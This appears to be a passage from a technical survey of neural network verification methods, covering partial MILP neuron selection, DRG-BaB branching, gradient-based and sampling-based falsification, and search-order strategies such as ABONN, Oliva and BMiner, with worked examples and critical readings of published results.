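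Other methods in Marabou show the same pattern. In the 2022 experiments, the verifier ERAN solved more problems than DeepSoI at short time limits, but DeepSoI overtook it beyond 30 seconds. Iterative propagation slowed Marabou down on easy problems and began to help only after about 500 seconds. The difficulty of a problem isn't known in advance, but a verifier can try fast methods first. In the lookahead experiments, α,β-CROWN does this by running an attack and an incomplete verifier before splitting.

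Most of the time spent on a learned rule goes into training it, before the first query. Compared with polarity, Swisa and Katz's agent saved about 79 seconds per safety query and 21 seconds per robustness query, so it would take roughly 90 safety queries or 350 robustness queries to make up for two hours of training. That would be worthwhile for someone who checks one network thousands of times, but a fixed rule would be better for checking a few properties on a new architecture.

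## Partial MILP and DRG-BaB: finding the neurons that made the proof fail

Neurify, BaBSR and Marabou's pseudo-impact all split neuron A first on the two-neuron network, although A has no relaxation error at (1, 1), where the proof fails. Two recent methods rank neurons by their relaxation error at the point where the proof fails. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) uses such a ranking to decide which neurons a MILP solver should treat exactly. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (March 2026) introduced DRG-BaB, a verifier that uses a similar ranking to choose splits.

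### Encoding a few neurons exactly

The exact MILP encoding gives each unstable ReLU a variable δ, which is 0 when the neuron is inactive and 1 when it is active. If δ can also take values between 0 and 1, the encoding becomes the triangle relaxation, and for a pre-activation x the output y can be largest at δ = (x − l)/(u − l). A fractional δ shows where the relaxation departs from the exact encoding. At (1, 1), A has x = 2, so its δ is 1, which the exact encoding allows. B has x = 0, so its δ is 0.5, and the relaxation treats B as half active.

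Encoding every unstable neuron exactly gives the true minimum of f, but each extra yes-or-no variable can double the solver's work. Liao and colleagues tried this on a digit-recognition network with only 500 ReLUs and set a limit of 10,000 seconds per image. The solver proved 40% of the images robust and took 6,100 seconds on average. α,β-CROWN proved the same share in an average of 1,026 seconds.

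Partial MILP is a compromise between the two encodings. The verifier chooses a small set of neurons and requires δ to be 0 or 1 only for those, which Liao and colleagues call "opening" the neurons. All the others keep their triangles.

The method is sound whichever neurons the verifier opens. The exact encoding allows every behaviour of the real network. Making some of the δ's continuous keeps all of these behaviours and can only add false ones, which can lower the computed minimum of f but never raise it. So if the minimum is positive, the property holds.

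Partial MILP is not complete, however. If the minimum is negative, the solution may be a spurious counterexample, with an impossible output at a neuron that the verifier did not encode exactly. The verifier can run the real network on that input, but if the network does not violate the property, the result is still inconclusive. An exact answer is guaranteed only if the verifier encodes all the unstable neurons exactly.

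On the two-neuron network, opening B alone gives a minimum of 0.25 and proves the property, while opening A alone leaves the minimum at −0.25. Splitting on the same neuron and taking the lower of the two halves' minimums gives the same bound. In general, opening K neurons gives the same result as solving a linear program for each of their 2ᴷ combinations of phases and keeping the lowest minimum. Gurobi, the solver Liao and colleagues use, runs its own branch and bound over these combinations and usually skips most of them.

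An exact encoding can also avoid yes-or-no variables, for example by requiring y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0, so that y must equal either 0 or x. These are called complementarity constraints, and they make the problem nonlinear. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) uses them within branch and bound to find upper bounds on the minimum of f. Any point that satisfies them is a true behaviour of the network, so the value of f there is at least the true minimum. The search stops when the upper and lower bounds are close enough together, or earlier if possible.

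### Earlier ways of choosing the neurons

Partial MILP works well only if a few neurons account for most of the error and the verifier can find them. When Huang and colleagues used the method in 2020, they opened only neurons in the layer directly before the one they were bounding. They ranked these by |w|(u − l), the size of the outgoing weight times the width of the neuron's range. On the two-neuron network, this score is 4 for A and 2 for B, so the ranking puts the wrong neuron first.

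*An RNN Based Framework for the MILP Problem in Robustness Verification* (2022) uses a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, to choose which relaxed neurons to tighten. The verifier repeats this process until it has repaired the failures that the relaxation caused.

Several works from 2024 make neuron importance their stated principle. The full title of *AccMILP* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach for accelerating verification "Based on Neuron Importance". *Neuron importance based verification of neural networks via divide and conquer* (Dong and colleagues, 2024) and the verifier BAVerify share this principle. But "importance" can mean a neuron's weight in the output, which makes A more important than B, or its part in the failed proof, which makes B more important.

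### The solution-aware score

Liao and colleagues measure importance by the second standard. They first relax every unstable neuron and solve a single linear program for the minimum of f. The solution contains a pre-activation x and an output y for each neuron. For a neuron in the last hidden layer with weight w in f, the solution-aware score (SAS) is

SAS = |w| × (y − ReLU(x)).

This score is the neuron's error at the solution multiplied by its effect on f. If w is positive, minimizing f pushes y down to the true ReLU value, so the score is zero.

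At (1, 1), A has a pre-activation of 2 and an output of 2, so its score is 0. B has a pre-activation of 0 and an output of 1 instead of the true 0, so its score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. B has the higher score, so the verifier opens it. The scores predict the gains exactly in this case, since opening A doesn't change the bound and opening B raises it by 0.5.

For a neuron one layer further back, the score has to account for the neurons in between. Let a be the earlier neuron and b a later one that it feeds with weight v. Replacing a's output by its true value changes b's pre-activation by

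Δx = v × (ReLU(x_a) − y_a).

The effect on b's output depends on which side of the triangle the solution lies:

- If b has a negative weight in f, the solver has pushed its output up to the upper line, so the output changes by u/(u − l) × Δx.
- If b has a positive weight in f, the solver has pushed its output down onto the ReLU itself, so the output changes by ReLU(x_b + Δx) − ReLU(x_b).

Multiplying each of these changes by b's weight in f and adding them up gives the score of a.

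BaBSR and FSB's first step use the factor u/(u − l) in both cases, because they have no solution to work from. Liao and colleagues call these global scores. Suppose neuron b's pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2, its weight is positive, and its pre-activation rises by 1. A global score counts this as a rise of 0.5 in the neuron's output. But if the pre-activation is 0.5 in the solution, the output rises by 1, and if it is −1.5, the output stays at 0. A global score can therefore be too high or too low.

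The solution-aware score can overestimate the gain from opening neuron a, but it never underestimates it. Liao and colleagues prove this by taking the relaxed solution, correcting a's output, and letting the change pass through the next layer as described above. The result satisfies all the constraints of the problem with a open, and its value of f is the old minimum plus the score. The new minimum can't be higher than that, so the gain is at most the score. A neuron with a score of zero is therefore safe to leave relaxed, but opening one with a high score may still gain little.

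### Many small problems instead of one large one

Liao and colleagues apply partial MILP to f and also use it to compute the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron. They work through the network layer by layer, choosing a new set of neurons to open each time. Tighter bounds make the triangles in the next layers smaller, and some neurons become stable.

The network with neurons C, D and E, which illustrated DeepSplit's indirect effect, shows the benefit. The triangle relaxation gives D a lower bound of −1, at (1, 1), where C's output is 1 instead of 0. C therefore scores 1, and opening it raises D's lower bound to 0. The same happens for E at (−1, −1). D and E are now stable, f becomes 0.5 + 2c, and the proof succeeds without opening any neurons in the final step.

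If a network has N neurons and each calculation opens K of them, partial MILP solves roughly N × 2ᴷ linear programs in the worst case. Branch and bound can need up to about 2ᴺ per output. These worst cases overstate partial MILP's advantage, because branch and bound closes most branches early on easy problems, while partial MILP always bounds every neuron. However, partial MILP can run the calculations for all neurons in a layer in parallel.

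Opening more neurons always helps the bounds, but with falling returns. Liao and colleagues measured this in the third layer of the 500-ReLU network for one image:

| Neurons opened | Average width of the bounds | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 42.1 |
| 25 | 1.06 | 139.9 |
| 29 | 1.00 | 373.1 |
| 116 (the maximum) | 0.90 | 3,300 |

The first 20 neurons give about 70% of the possible improvement in just over 1% of the time. After about 25 neurons, the time grows steeply, as expected from the exponential worst case.

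The verifier therefore opens fewer neurons as the linear programs get larger. On the fully connected networks, it opens 48 neurons to bound each neuron in the second layer, 21 to 24 in the third, 11 to 14 in the fourth and 6 to 9 in the fifth. It opens 14 to 17 for the output, where accuracy matters most and there are few neurons to bound. Within each range, it adds a neuron only if its score is above 0.01, which is safe because the score never underestimates the gain.

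The value of accurate hidden bounds is also why Liao and colleagues prefer solving many small problems to opening neurons for the output alone. An earlier method by another group repeatedly bounded the same output, opening more neurons each time. According to Liao and colleagues, it scaled to only about 500 neurons because it opened too many and couldn't run its steps in parallel.

### How well the choice works

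Liao and colleagues compared the rankings on a CIFAR10 image and CNN-B-Adv, a convolutional network with 16,634 ReLUs. They opened up to 30 neurons and measured the average width of the bounds in the network's fourth layer. Four neurons chosen by the solution-aware score gave about the same width as 24 chosen by Huang and colleagues' rule, and ten gave about the same width as 22 chosen by the global score from FSB. On a second image, the global score needed about three times as many neurons as the solution-aware score.

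That global score is only FSB's formula. FSB then tests its candidates by computing real bounds, a step Liao and colleagues left out because it doesn't fit partial MILP. So the experiment shows that the new score beats an estimate made without a solution, but not that it beats testing the candidates.

The saving in time is also smaller than the saving in neurons, because many of the neurons that the global score picks have no effect on the bound and add little work for the solver. Both scores did much better than giving Gurobi the full encoding and stopping it early. In the seventh layer of a digit network, partial MILP with six opened neurons reached an average width of 2.8 in 21 seconds, while the full encoding took 407 seconds to reach the same width.

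The complete verifier, Hybrid MILP, runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds to decide the easy images, then uses partial MILP on the rest. Liao and colleagues tested it mainly on networks not trained to be easy to verify. Even raising α,β-CROWN's time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds reduced the share of undecided images on these networks by at most five percentage points.

The next table gives the percentage of undecided images among the first 100, with the average time per image in brackets. The first five networks classify digits, and their names give the number of layers and neurons per layer. Refined β-CROWN first uses full MILP to compute accurate bounds for as many early neurons as it can, then runs branch and bound.

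| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000-second limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| 5×200 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| 8×100 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| 8×200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| 6×500 | 50% (1,002 s) | too large | 10% (402 s) |
| CNN-B-Adv | 20% (373 s) | too large | 11% (417 s) |

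Hybrid MILP leaves 9 to 46 percentage points fewer images undecided than plain α,β-CROWN, usually in much less time. It uses 20 CPU threads, while α,β-CROWN runs on a GPU.

I't would be wrong to credit all of this to the score.

On the two five-layer networks, Refined β-CROWN does almost as well as Hybrid MILP without choosing neurons, so most of the improvement there comes from accurate bounds on the hidden neurons. Choosing neurons matters more as networks grow and full MILP becomes too slow to use on every neuron. On 8×200, Hybrid MILP leaves half as many images undecided as Refined β-CROWN, and it still works on the two largest networks.

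The networks in the table are also ones where branch and bound does badly. On a much larger network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN settled every image in about two seconds and left none for partial MILP. Liao and colleagues didn't run GCP-CROWN, the extension that adds cutting planes, because it needs a commercial solver they didn't have. From published results on similar images, they estimate that GCP-CROWN proves about 2% more images than α,β-CROWN on CNN-B-Adv.

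### DRG-BaB: splitting where the relaxation fails

DRG-BaB applies the same idea to splits inside α,β-CROWN. It treats verification as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method from program verification. The verifier checks a simplified model and uses any spurious counterexample it finds to decide where the model needs more detail. Other neural network verifiers use this method on networks with merged neurons, as in *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (2025), where the counterexample helps decide which neurons to restore. DRG-BaB instead keeps the whole network and refines the relaxation.

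DRG-BaB first needs the spurious counterexample, which the paper calls a witness. A linear program would find one, but solving it would hold up a GPU that handles thousands of sub-problems at once. An adversarial attack is faster, but when it fails, it returns an input that satisfies the property, which gives no information about the relaxation. DRG-BaB instead uses the linear lower bound on f that bound propagation has already computed. For each input, it takes the lower end of the range if the coefficient is positive or zero, and the upper end if it is negative. On the two-neuron network, the bound is 0.75 − 0.75·x1 − 0.25·x2, so the witness is (1, 1).

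DRG-BaB then runs the real network on the witness, in case it is a true counterexample. If not, it scores each unstable neuron. Let k be the coefficient of the neuron's output in the lower bound on f, and x its pre-activation at the witness. The score is

|k| × (upper line at x − ReLU(x)) if k is negative, and 0 otherwise.

The second factor is the directional relaxation gap (DRG). In the two-neuron network, A has a coefficient of −1 and a gap of 0, while B has a coefficient of −0.5 and a gap of 1. A therefore scores 0 and B scores 0.5, the same as with the solution-aware score. DRG-BaB splits B and finishes in three problems.

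The score ignores neurons with a positive coefficient for a reason specific to α,β-CROWN. For these neurons, the lower bound on f uses the neuron's lower line, and α,β-CROWN can reduce that line's error by adjusting its slope α. The upper line cannot be adjusted this way because the neuron's bounds fix both of its ends, so only tighter bounds or a split can improve it.

The DRG-BaB paper motivates the score with two neurons of equal weight. One ranges from −2 to 18, with a pre-activation of 8 at the witness, and the other ranges from −4 to 4, with a pre-activation of 0. The gaps are 1 and 2, so the narrower neuron is the better one to split. This is a good argument against ranking by width, but not against BaBSR. The triangles' greatest errors are 1.8 and 2, so with zero biases BaBSR would choose the narrower neuron too. The two-neuron network is a better example because BaBSR chooses wrongly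 there.

### What DRG-BaB gained

The experiments compare DRG-BaB with BaBSR and FSB, all within α,β-CROWN. They use a convolutional digit network and three CIFAR10 networks called Base, Wide and Deep, which are apparently the same three as in the β-CROWN experiments. Each cell gives the mean number of branches (median in brackets), the mean time in seconds and the share of timeouts.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
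|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699 (1) / 9.8 / 0% | 8 (0) / 7.1 / 0% | 6 (0) / 10.3 / 0% |
| Wide | 33,533 (5) / 25.2 / 3% | 52,884 (4) / 30.9 / 4% | 19,768 (3) / 19.6 / 2% |
| Base | 63,474 (52) / 40.7 / 5% | 48,757 (50) / 29.4 / 4% | 34,936 (32) / 26.1 / 3% |
| Digits | 911 (0) / 8.5 / 1% | 996 (0) / 9.6 / 1% | 651 (0) / 8.4 / 1% |

DRG-BaB was faster than BaBSR on Deep and Base and slower on the other two networks. A few hard properties account for nearly all of the drop from 1,699 branches to 8 on Deep, since BaBSR's median there was only 1. FSB, which Davis and colleagues treat as a special case of lookahead, needed the fewest branches on all four networks. It was also faster than DRG-BaB on every network except Deep, even though it spends more time on each choice.

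The means depend heavily on timeouts. A run that reaches the time limit can explore about a million branches, so among roughly 100 properties, one such run adds about 10,000 to the mean. One or two properties could account for DRG-BaB's worse result on Wide and part of its better result on Base. The paper also reports how often DRG-BaB did at least as well as BaBSR. On Wide, for example, it needed no more branches than BaBSR 83% of the time. This figure includes ties, and many properties need hardly any branches with either rule.

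A second set of experiments changed one part of the score at a time:

| Version | Deep: mean branches / seconds | Wide: mean branches / seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 8 / 7.1 | 52,884 / 30.9 |
| Gap at the centre of the input region | 11 / 7.5 | 79,847 / 45.1 |
| Height of the upper line at zero, with no witness | 11,385 / 14.9 | 96,097 / 55.2 |
| Real network's gradient instead of k | 310,939 / 212.1 | 695,209 / 398.0 |

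The coefficient k matters most. The real gradient is zero for any neuron that is inactive at the witness, even if its relaxation error blocks the proof. B is a borderline case because its pre-activation at (1, 1) is exactly 0, where software usually sets the ReLU's derivative to 0. Both neurons would then score 0.

The evidence that the witness itself helps is weaker. On Deep, measuring the gap at the centre of the region worked almost as well as measuring it at the witness. On Wide, using the witness reduced branches by a third, but even the full score did worse than BaBSR.

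The paper also compared the score with a symmetric version that includes the lower line's error. On Base, the one-sided score cut the average number of branches from 43,855 to 578 on properties that both versions solved, and cut the total time by about 70%. Over the three CIFAR10 networks, the symmetric version needed fewer branches on only one property. The paper's summary row doesn't match the rows above it, but those rows all favor the one-sided score. Leaving out the lower line's error makes sense because adjusting α can fix it.

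### When one point misleads

A bound can fail at several points for different reasons, so a score computed at one of them can overestimate the gain from a split. Suppose B's weight in the two-neuron network is 1 instead of 0.5. The relaxed bound becomes 0.25 − x1, which is −0.75 along the whole edge where x1 = 1. If the solver returns (1, 1), B scores 1 and A scores 0. But after a split on B, the bound in the active half is still −0.75, because the minimum moves to (1, −1), where the error comes from A. The predicted gain was 1, but the actual gain is 0. Splitting A first would have been no better, so the ranking does no harm in this case.

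For the same reason, a score from one point goes out of date as soon as the verifier splits. Liao and colleagues tested this by fixing the order in which Gurobi branches on the opened neurons. With 45 opened neurons, Gurobi took 252 seconds using its own order, which adapts to each branch, 448 seconds using the order of the solution-aware scores, and 251 seconds using the order of the global scores. They explain that the solution-aware order is accurate for only one branch. It works well for choosing which neurons to open, where the solver still considers all their phases, but poorly as a fixed order for splitting them. DRG-BaB avoids this problem by computing a new witness for every sub-problem.

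Another weakness is that DRG-BaB computes its witness from the input ranges alone and ignores earlier splits, so the witness can fall outside the sub-problem. In the example that introduced β-CROWN, the verifier had fixed B as inactive and obtained the bound 1.5 − x1. DRG-BaB's rule would give (1, −1) as the witness, where B is active. The bound is positive there, so the verifier would close this sub-problem anyway, but in one that stays open, the score could measure errors at an input that the sub-problem excludes.

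Both scores also leave out the indirect effect that DeepSplit counts. In the network with C, D and E, C's output is at its true value of 0 at the relaxed minimum of f, so the solution-aware score of C for f is 0. DRG-BaB also gives C a score of 0, because C's coefficient is positive, so like BaBSR it would split D or E first. Liao and colleagues' verifier avoids this problem by opening C earlier, when it computes the bounds of D and E.

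## Searching for a counterexample first: VeriNet, ABONN and Oliva

DRG-BaB, partial MILP and the earlier rankings are mainly designed to shorten proofs, but many properties people check are false. A proof has to close every sub-problem, while one counterexample is enough to refute a property. Falsification, which means looking for a counterexample without trying to prove the property, is usually much faster than a proof, so many verifiers run it first.

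A failed search proves nothing, because infinitely many inputs remain untried. Suppose the constant in the two-neuron network is 1.9 instead of 2.25:

f = 1.9 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − 0.5·ReLU(x1 − x2).

The minimum, at (1, 1), is now −0.1, so the property is false. But the inputs that violate it fill only about 1/533 of the square, in a small patch at that corner. A test of 1,000 random inputs has a 15% chance of finding no counterexample. The same test on the original network would never find one, so if a test finds none, we can't tell which of the two networks it was run on.

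### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack is projected gradient descent. It resembles training, except that it changes the input and leaves the weights alone:

1. Pick a starting point in the region, often at random.
2. Compute the derivative of f with respect to each input.
3. Move each input by a fixed step η in the direction that lowers f. Input xᵢ becomes xᵢ − η·sign(∂f/∂xᵢ).
4. If an input has left its range, move it back to the nearest end of the range. This is the projection.
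5. If f is now zero or negative, report a counterexample. Otherwise return to step 2, and after a set number of steps, start again from another point.

Suppose the search starts at (0.2, 0.1) with a step of 1. Both neurons are active there, so f = 1.9 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, which equals 1.55. Both derivatives are negative, so the search raises both inputs, to (1.2, 1.1), and then clips them to (1, 1). At that point f is −0.1, so one step refutes the property.

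The search fails from other starting points. In a quarter of the square both neurons are inactive, so f is flat and the search never moves. In another quarter only B is active, and the search goes to (1, −1), where f is 0.9. A's pre-activation is exactly 0 at that point, so A counts as flat and the search stays there, even though raising x2 would lower f. Half of all starting points therefore fail, which is why verifiers try several. The chance that ten random starts all fail is about one in a thousand.

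The attack needs only ordinary forward and backward passes through the network, and a GPU can run it from many starting points at once. If it succeeds, the verifier can skip the proof. Even a failed attack usually adds little computation compared with the proof that follows.

### VeriNet: starting from the failed proof

A search from random starting points uses no information from the proof attempt. VeriNet, which Henriksen and Lomuscio built in 2020 before DeepSplit, also searches for counterexamples during the proof. When its linear program returns a spurious counterexample, VeriNet runs gradient descent on the real network from that input to look for a real violation nearby. DRG-BaB uses the same kind of point to choose a split.

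This can help, for example, if we add the term 4·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.95) to the network with the constant 1.9. The new term is zero except very close to the corner (1, 1), where it raises f to 0.1. Neurify's relaxation still has its minimum at (1, 1), so this corner is now a spurious counterexample. The gradient there shows that f falls when both inputs decrease. One step of size 0.02 leads to (0.98, 0.98), where f is −0.02, so this point is a real counterexample.

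The large step that worked earlier would miss it. From (0.2, 0.1), a step of 1 leads to (1, 1), and the next leads back to (0, 0), where the search stops moving. A spurious counterexample can be a good starting point for a search with small steps, because the relaxation has already picked it out from the whole region.

Each split changes the relaxation and may produce a new starting point, so this kind of search can continue throughout the proof. If the property is true, all of these searches fail and waste time.

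### Property-directed testing: falsification without gradients

In *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, Das and Mohalik (2021) use no gradients. They point out that a ReLU network may not have a gradient everywhere, and that a method that only runs the network works with any activation function. Their tool, FFN, first turns the property into a goal for one output. For example, the second standard ACAS Xu property requires that the score for "clear of conflict" is never the highest, so FFN looks for inputs that make this score as large as possible.

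FFN then repeats three steps:

1. Run the network on a batch of random inputs from the current ranges, and stop if one of them violates the property. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, a batch has 150 samples.
2. Separate the few best samples from the rest.
3. Pick one input variable and one of the best samples at random. For each of the worse samples, shorten that variable's range so that it excludes the worse sample but keeps the good one.

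In a small example from the paper, the property is that the output stays below 15. The first three samples give 8, 14 and 13. FFN keeps the input (6, 4), which gave 14, and narrows x1 from [4, 6] to 6. In a later round it tries (6, 5), which gives 16 and refutes the property.

The narrowing relies on a few samples, so it may exclude every counterexample. FFN stops when every range is narrower than 10⁻⁶ or after 60 seconds, and can then restart with different random numbers. Raising one output is also only an indirect way to violate a property that compares several outputs, since the others may rise too.

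Das and Mohalik ran FFN on the 45 ACAS Xu networks and ten properties, and compared it with the complete verifiers nnenum and Neurify. FFN found a counterexample in every case where nnenum had found one, including 43 networks that violate the second property. On one of these, nnenum took 50 seconds, Neurify 6 seconds and FFN half a second. Neurify was faster than FFN in two cases, and nnenum was faster than FFN in two others.

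These times favour FFN. Das and Mohalik ran it 100 times on each case, but they compared times only for cases where it succeeded in more than 90 runs, and they averaged only the successful runs. FFN gave no answer on true properties. Running it on all 450 combinations of network and property took about 4.5 hours, an average of 36 seconds each, and wherever it found nothing, a verifier still had to do the whole proof. The experiments cover only networks with five inputs, and narrowing one range per round would probably be much slower on an image with hundreds of inputs.

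### Counterexample potentiality

Attacks like these test single inputs. A verifier can also look for counterexamples by changing the order in which it visits sub-problems, and it can still prove the property if there are none. This order is separate from the choice of neuron, so it can be combined with any branching heuristic. Two related verifiers from 2025, ABONN and Oliva, use DeepSplit to choose the neuron, then use a second score to decide which sub-problem to split next.

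The second score, counterexample potentiality, estimates how likely a sub-problem is to contain a counterexample. Let p be the verifier's lower bound on f in the sub-problem, d the number of neurons fixed so far, and K the number of ReLUs in the network. If p is negative and the verifier has found only a spurious counterexample, the score is

λ·d/K + (1 − λ)·p/p_min,

where p_min is apparently the lowest bound in the tree and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Both verifiers use λ = 0.5. A sub-problem that the verifier has proved scores −∞, and one with a real counterexample scores +∞, which ends the search.

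The first term is included because each fixed neuron removes some relaxation error, so if the bound is still negative after many splits, the relaxation is less likely to be the cause. The second term favours sub-problems that are far from being proved.

In large networks, the first term hardly affects the order, which depends almost entirely on the bound. For a network with 6,244 ReLUs, 20 additional splits raise the score by only 0.0016, the same as lowering the bound by 0.3% of p_min.

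The paper that introduced Oliva illustrates the method with a network of four ReLUs. The original problem has a bound of −2.1, and the first split gives two sub-problems, one with a bound of −1.8 and a score of 0.55, the other with a bound of −2 and a score of 0.60. A breadth-first verifier, which takes sub-problems in the order they arise, splits both and finds a counterexample in the last of the four new sub-problems, after computing seven bounds. Oliva splits the sub-problem with the score of 0.60 first and finds the same counterexample after computing five.

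### ABONN: Monte Carlo tree search

The score is only an estimate, so always following it could keep the verifier in the wrong part of the tree. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, address this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that divides its effort between promising branches and neglected ones. In each round, their verifier ABONN starts at the original problem and moves down the tree until it reaches a sub-problem that it has not split yet. At each fork on the way, it takes the half with the larger value of

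R + c·√(2·ln N / n).

Here R is the highest potentiality found in that half, n is the number of sub-problems visited in it, and N is the number visited in the part of the tree that starts at the fork. ABONN then splits the sub-problem it has reached, bounds both halves, and updates R and the counts on the way back up the tree.

The square root is larger for halves that ABONN has visited less. With the default setting of c = 0.2, both halves of the first split start with a bonus of 0.30. After ABONN splits one of them, its bonus drops to 0.21 and the other's rises to 0.36. ABONN therefore visits the other half next, unless that half's potentiality is at least 0.15 lower. Monte Carlo methods normally rely on random trials, but ABONN uses the bound instead and makes no random choices.

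Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 robustness properties of five networks. Two are fully connected networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the other three are Base, Wide and Deep, the CIFAR10 classifiers from the α,β-CROWN experiments. The main baseline was breadth-first search with the same bounds and branching heuristic. Within 1,000 seconds per property, ABONN solved 248 of the 336 CIFAR10 problems, compared with 76 for breadth-first search and 110 for α,β-CROWN. On MNIST, ABONN solved 149 of 216 problems and breadth-first search solved 154.

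The reported speedups over breadth-first search are inconsistent. The abstract gives speedups of up to 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR10, but the results section gives about 1 to 5 times on MNIST and about 20 to 80 times on CIFAR10.

### Oliva: greedy search and simulated annealing

In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) replaced the Monte Carlo rule with two others. Oliva's greedy variant always moves to the half with the higher potentiality, as ABONN would with c = 0.

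The second variant is based on simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts many poor moves at first and fewer later. Its "temperature" T starts at 1 and falls by 1% each round. If the potentialities of two halves differ by d, then with probability exp(−d/T) Oliva picks one of them at random, and otherwise it takes the better one. For a difference of 0.05, it takes the worse half about 48% of the time at the start, 18% after 300 rounds and almost never after 500. Because the choices are random, running the search again can explore the tree in a different order.

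Zhang and colleagues tested both variants on 690 problems from the same kinds of networks, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds. They added NeuralSAT, a verifier based on satisfiability solving, as a baseline. NeuralSAT first ran a random attack to catch easy violations, and Zhang and colleagues cite Das and Mohalik for this method. The table shows how many problems each verifier solved.

| Network (problems) | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
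|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers (100) | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 layers (78) | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| Base (173) | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
| Deep (143) | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| Wide (196) | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |
| Total (690) | 276 | 307 | 343 | 539 | 510 |

Oliva's headline speedups over breadth-first search are up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR10. Both are the largest values for any single problem, and neither is a comparison with α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. The median speedup was about 2.2 over all problems, about 7 on Base, and between 1.0 and 1.2 on the MNIST networks. On one MNIST problem, the greedy variant took 50 times as long as breadth-first search, although Zhang and colleagues argue that changing the search order should not make verification much slower.

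The annealing variant gave similar results. In five repeated runs, its times were mostly between half and twice those of the greedy variant. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with ABONN on 34 false properties. On those that took more than 300 seconds, its repeated runs often found a counterexample where ABONN found none. ABONN makes the same choices every time, so it had only one attempt.

### False properties and true ones

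The order should help mainly with false properties. If the property is true and the branching heuristic considers only the current sub-problem, the tree is the same in any order.

Zhang and colleagues' results mostly fit this. On the false properties that both methods settled, the greedy variant was typically about 2.5 times as fast as breadth-first search on Base and 3 times as fast on Deep. The two methods took about the same time on true properties. Fukuda and colleagues found the same pattern on their smaller MNIST network, but on Deep, ABONN was also faster on true properties. They suggest that the new order somehow led DeepSplit to choose better neurons, but leave the question to future work.

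The totals in the table don't separate true from false properties. But if the order makes no difference to proofs, nearly all of the 263 additional problems that greedy Oliva solved must involve false properties. It is unclear how many of these a gradient attack would have refuted in a few seconds. Greedy Oliva solved 226 problems that NeuralSAT did not, so NeuralSAT's random attack evidently missed many violations. But neither paper tests the new order only on properties that projected gradient descent failed to refute, which are the cases where a verifier would need it.

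Breadth-first search is also a weak baseline. It finishes each level of the tree before starting the next, so it reaches the deeper sub-problems, where the relaxation is more accurate, very late. Zhang and colleagues varied λ between 0 and 1 on 25 problems from the Wide network, and the average speedup stayed between 3.4 and 4.7. With λ = 1, the score does not depend on the bound and Oliva goes to the deepest open sub-problem, yet it was more than three times as fast as breadth-first search. Most of the gain on these problems therefore came from exploring deep sub-problems early, and estimating where a counterexample might lie contributed less.

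The comparison with α,β-CROWN has a further problem, because the experiments ran on an 8-core processor and α,β-CROWN is designed for a GPU. On a GPU, all the sub-problems may fit into one batch, in which case their order makes no difference.

Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method by Guo and colleagues that orders larger sub-problems, one for each wrong label an image classifier could assign. It starts with the labels most similar to the correct one, since the network is more likely to confuse those.

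### BMiner: skipping sub-problems on the way to a proof

In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) returned to true properties. Along any path down the tree, the bound usually rises with each split until the verifier can close the sub-problem. Ren and colleagues call the set of these closing points, one for each path, the verdict boundary. Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound at every step of the path, although only the last one proves anything. Their verifier, BMiner, fixes several neurons at once and skips some of the intermediate steps.

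One version, BMiner-E, uses exponential search. It tries to prove the sub-problems 1, 2, 4 and 8 splits further down, and so on, until it succeeds. It then uses binary search between the last failure and the first success to find the earliest sub-problem it can prove. Stopping there avoids unnecessary work, because each split on the path leaves a side branch, in which that neuron has the opposite phase, and the verifier has to prove the side branches too.

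BMiner-G estimates the closing point from the rate at which the bound has risen. If the bound is −2 for the original problem and −1.2 after four splits, it has risen by 0.2 per split. At that rate it would reach zero after ten splits, so BMiner-G tries the tenth split next and corrects its estimate if necessary.

Both versions assume that the bound rises steadily, but in α,β-CROWN it can fall, because the slopes found after a split may be worse than the earlier ones. Ren and colleagues found that on four of their five networks, the bound never fell on at least 97% of the paths. On the four-layer MNIST network, the share was only 72%, but most of the drops were local. A drop can misdirect the search, but it cannot produce a false proof, since BMiner closes a sub-problem only when its bound is positive.

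Skipping steps also affects the choice of neurons. FSB normally chooses one neuron at a time and uses the new bounds for the next choice. BMiner chooses several of the highest-scoring neurons at once, so the later choices rely on scores that may be out of date.

If the tree stays the same, BMiner can skip at most about half of the bound computations. A tree with L sub-problems that close has L − 1 that had to be split, and a proof still needs the L successful bounds.

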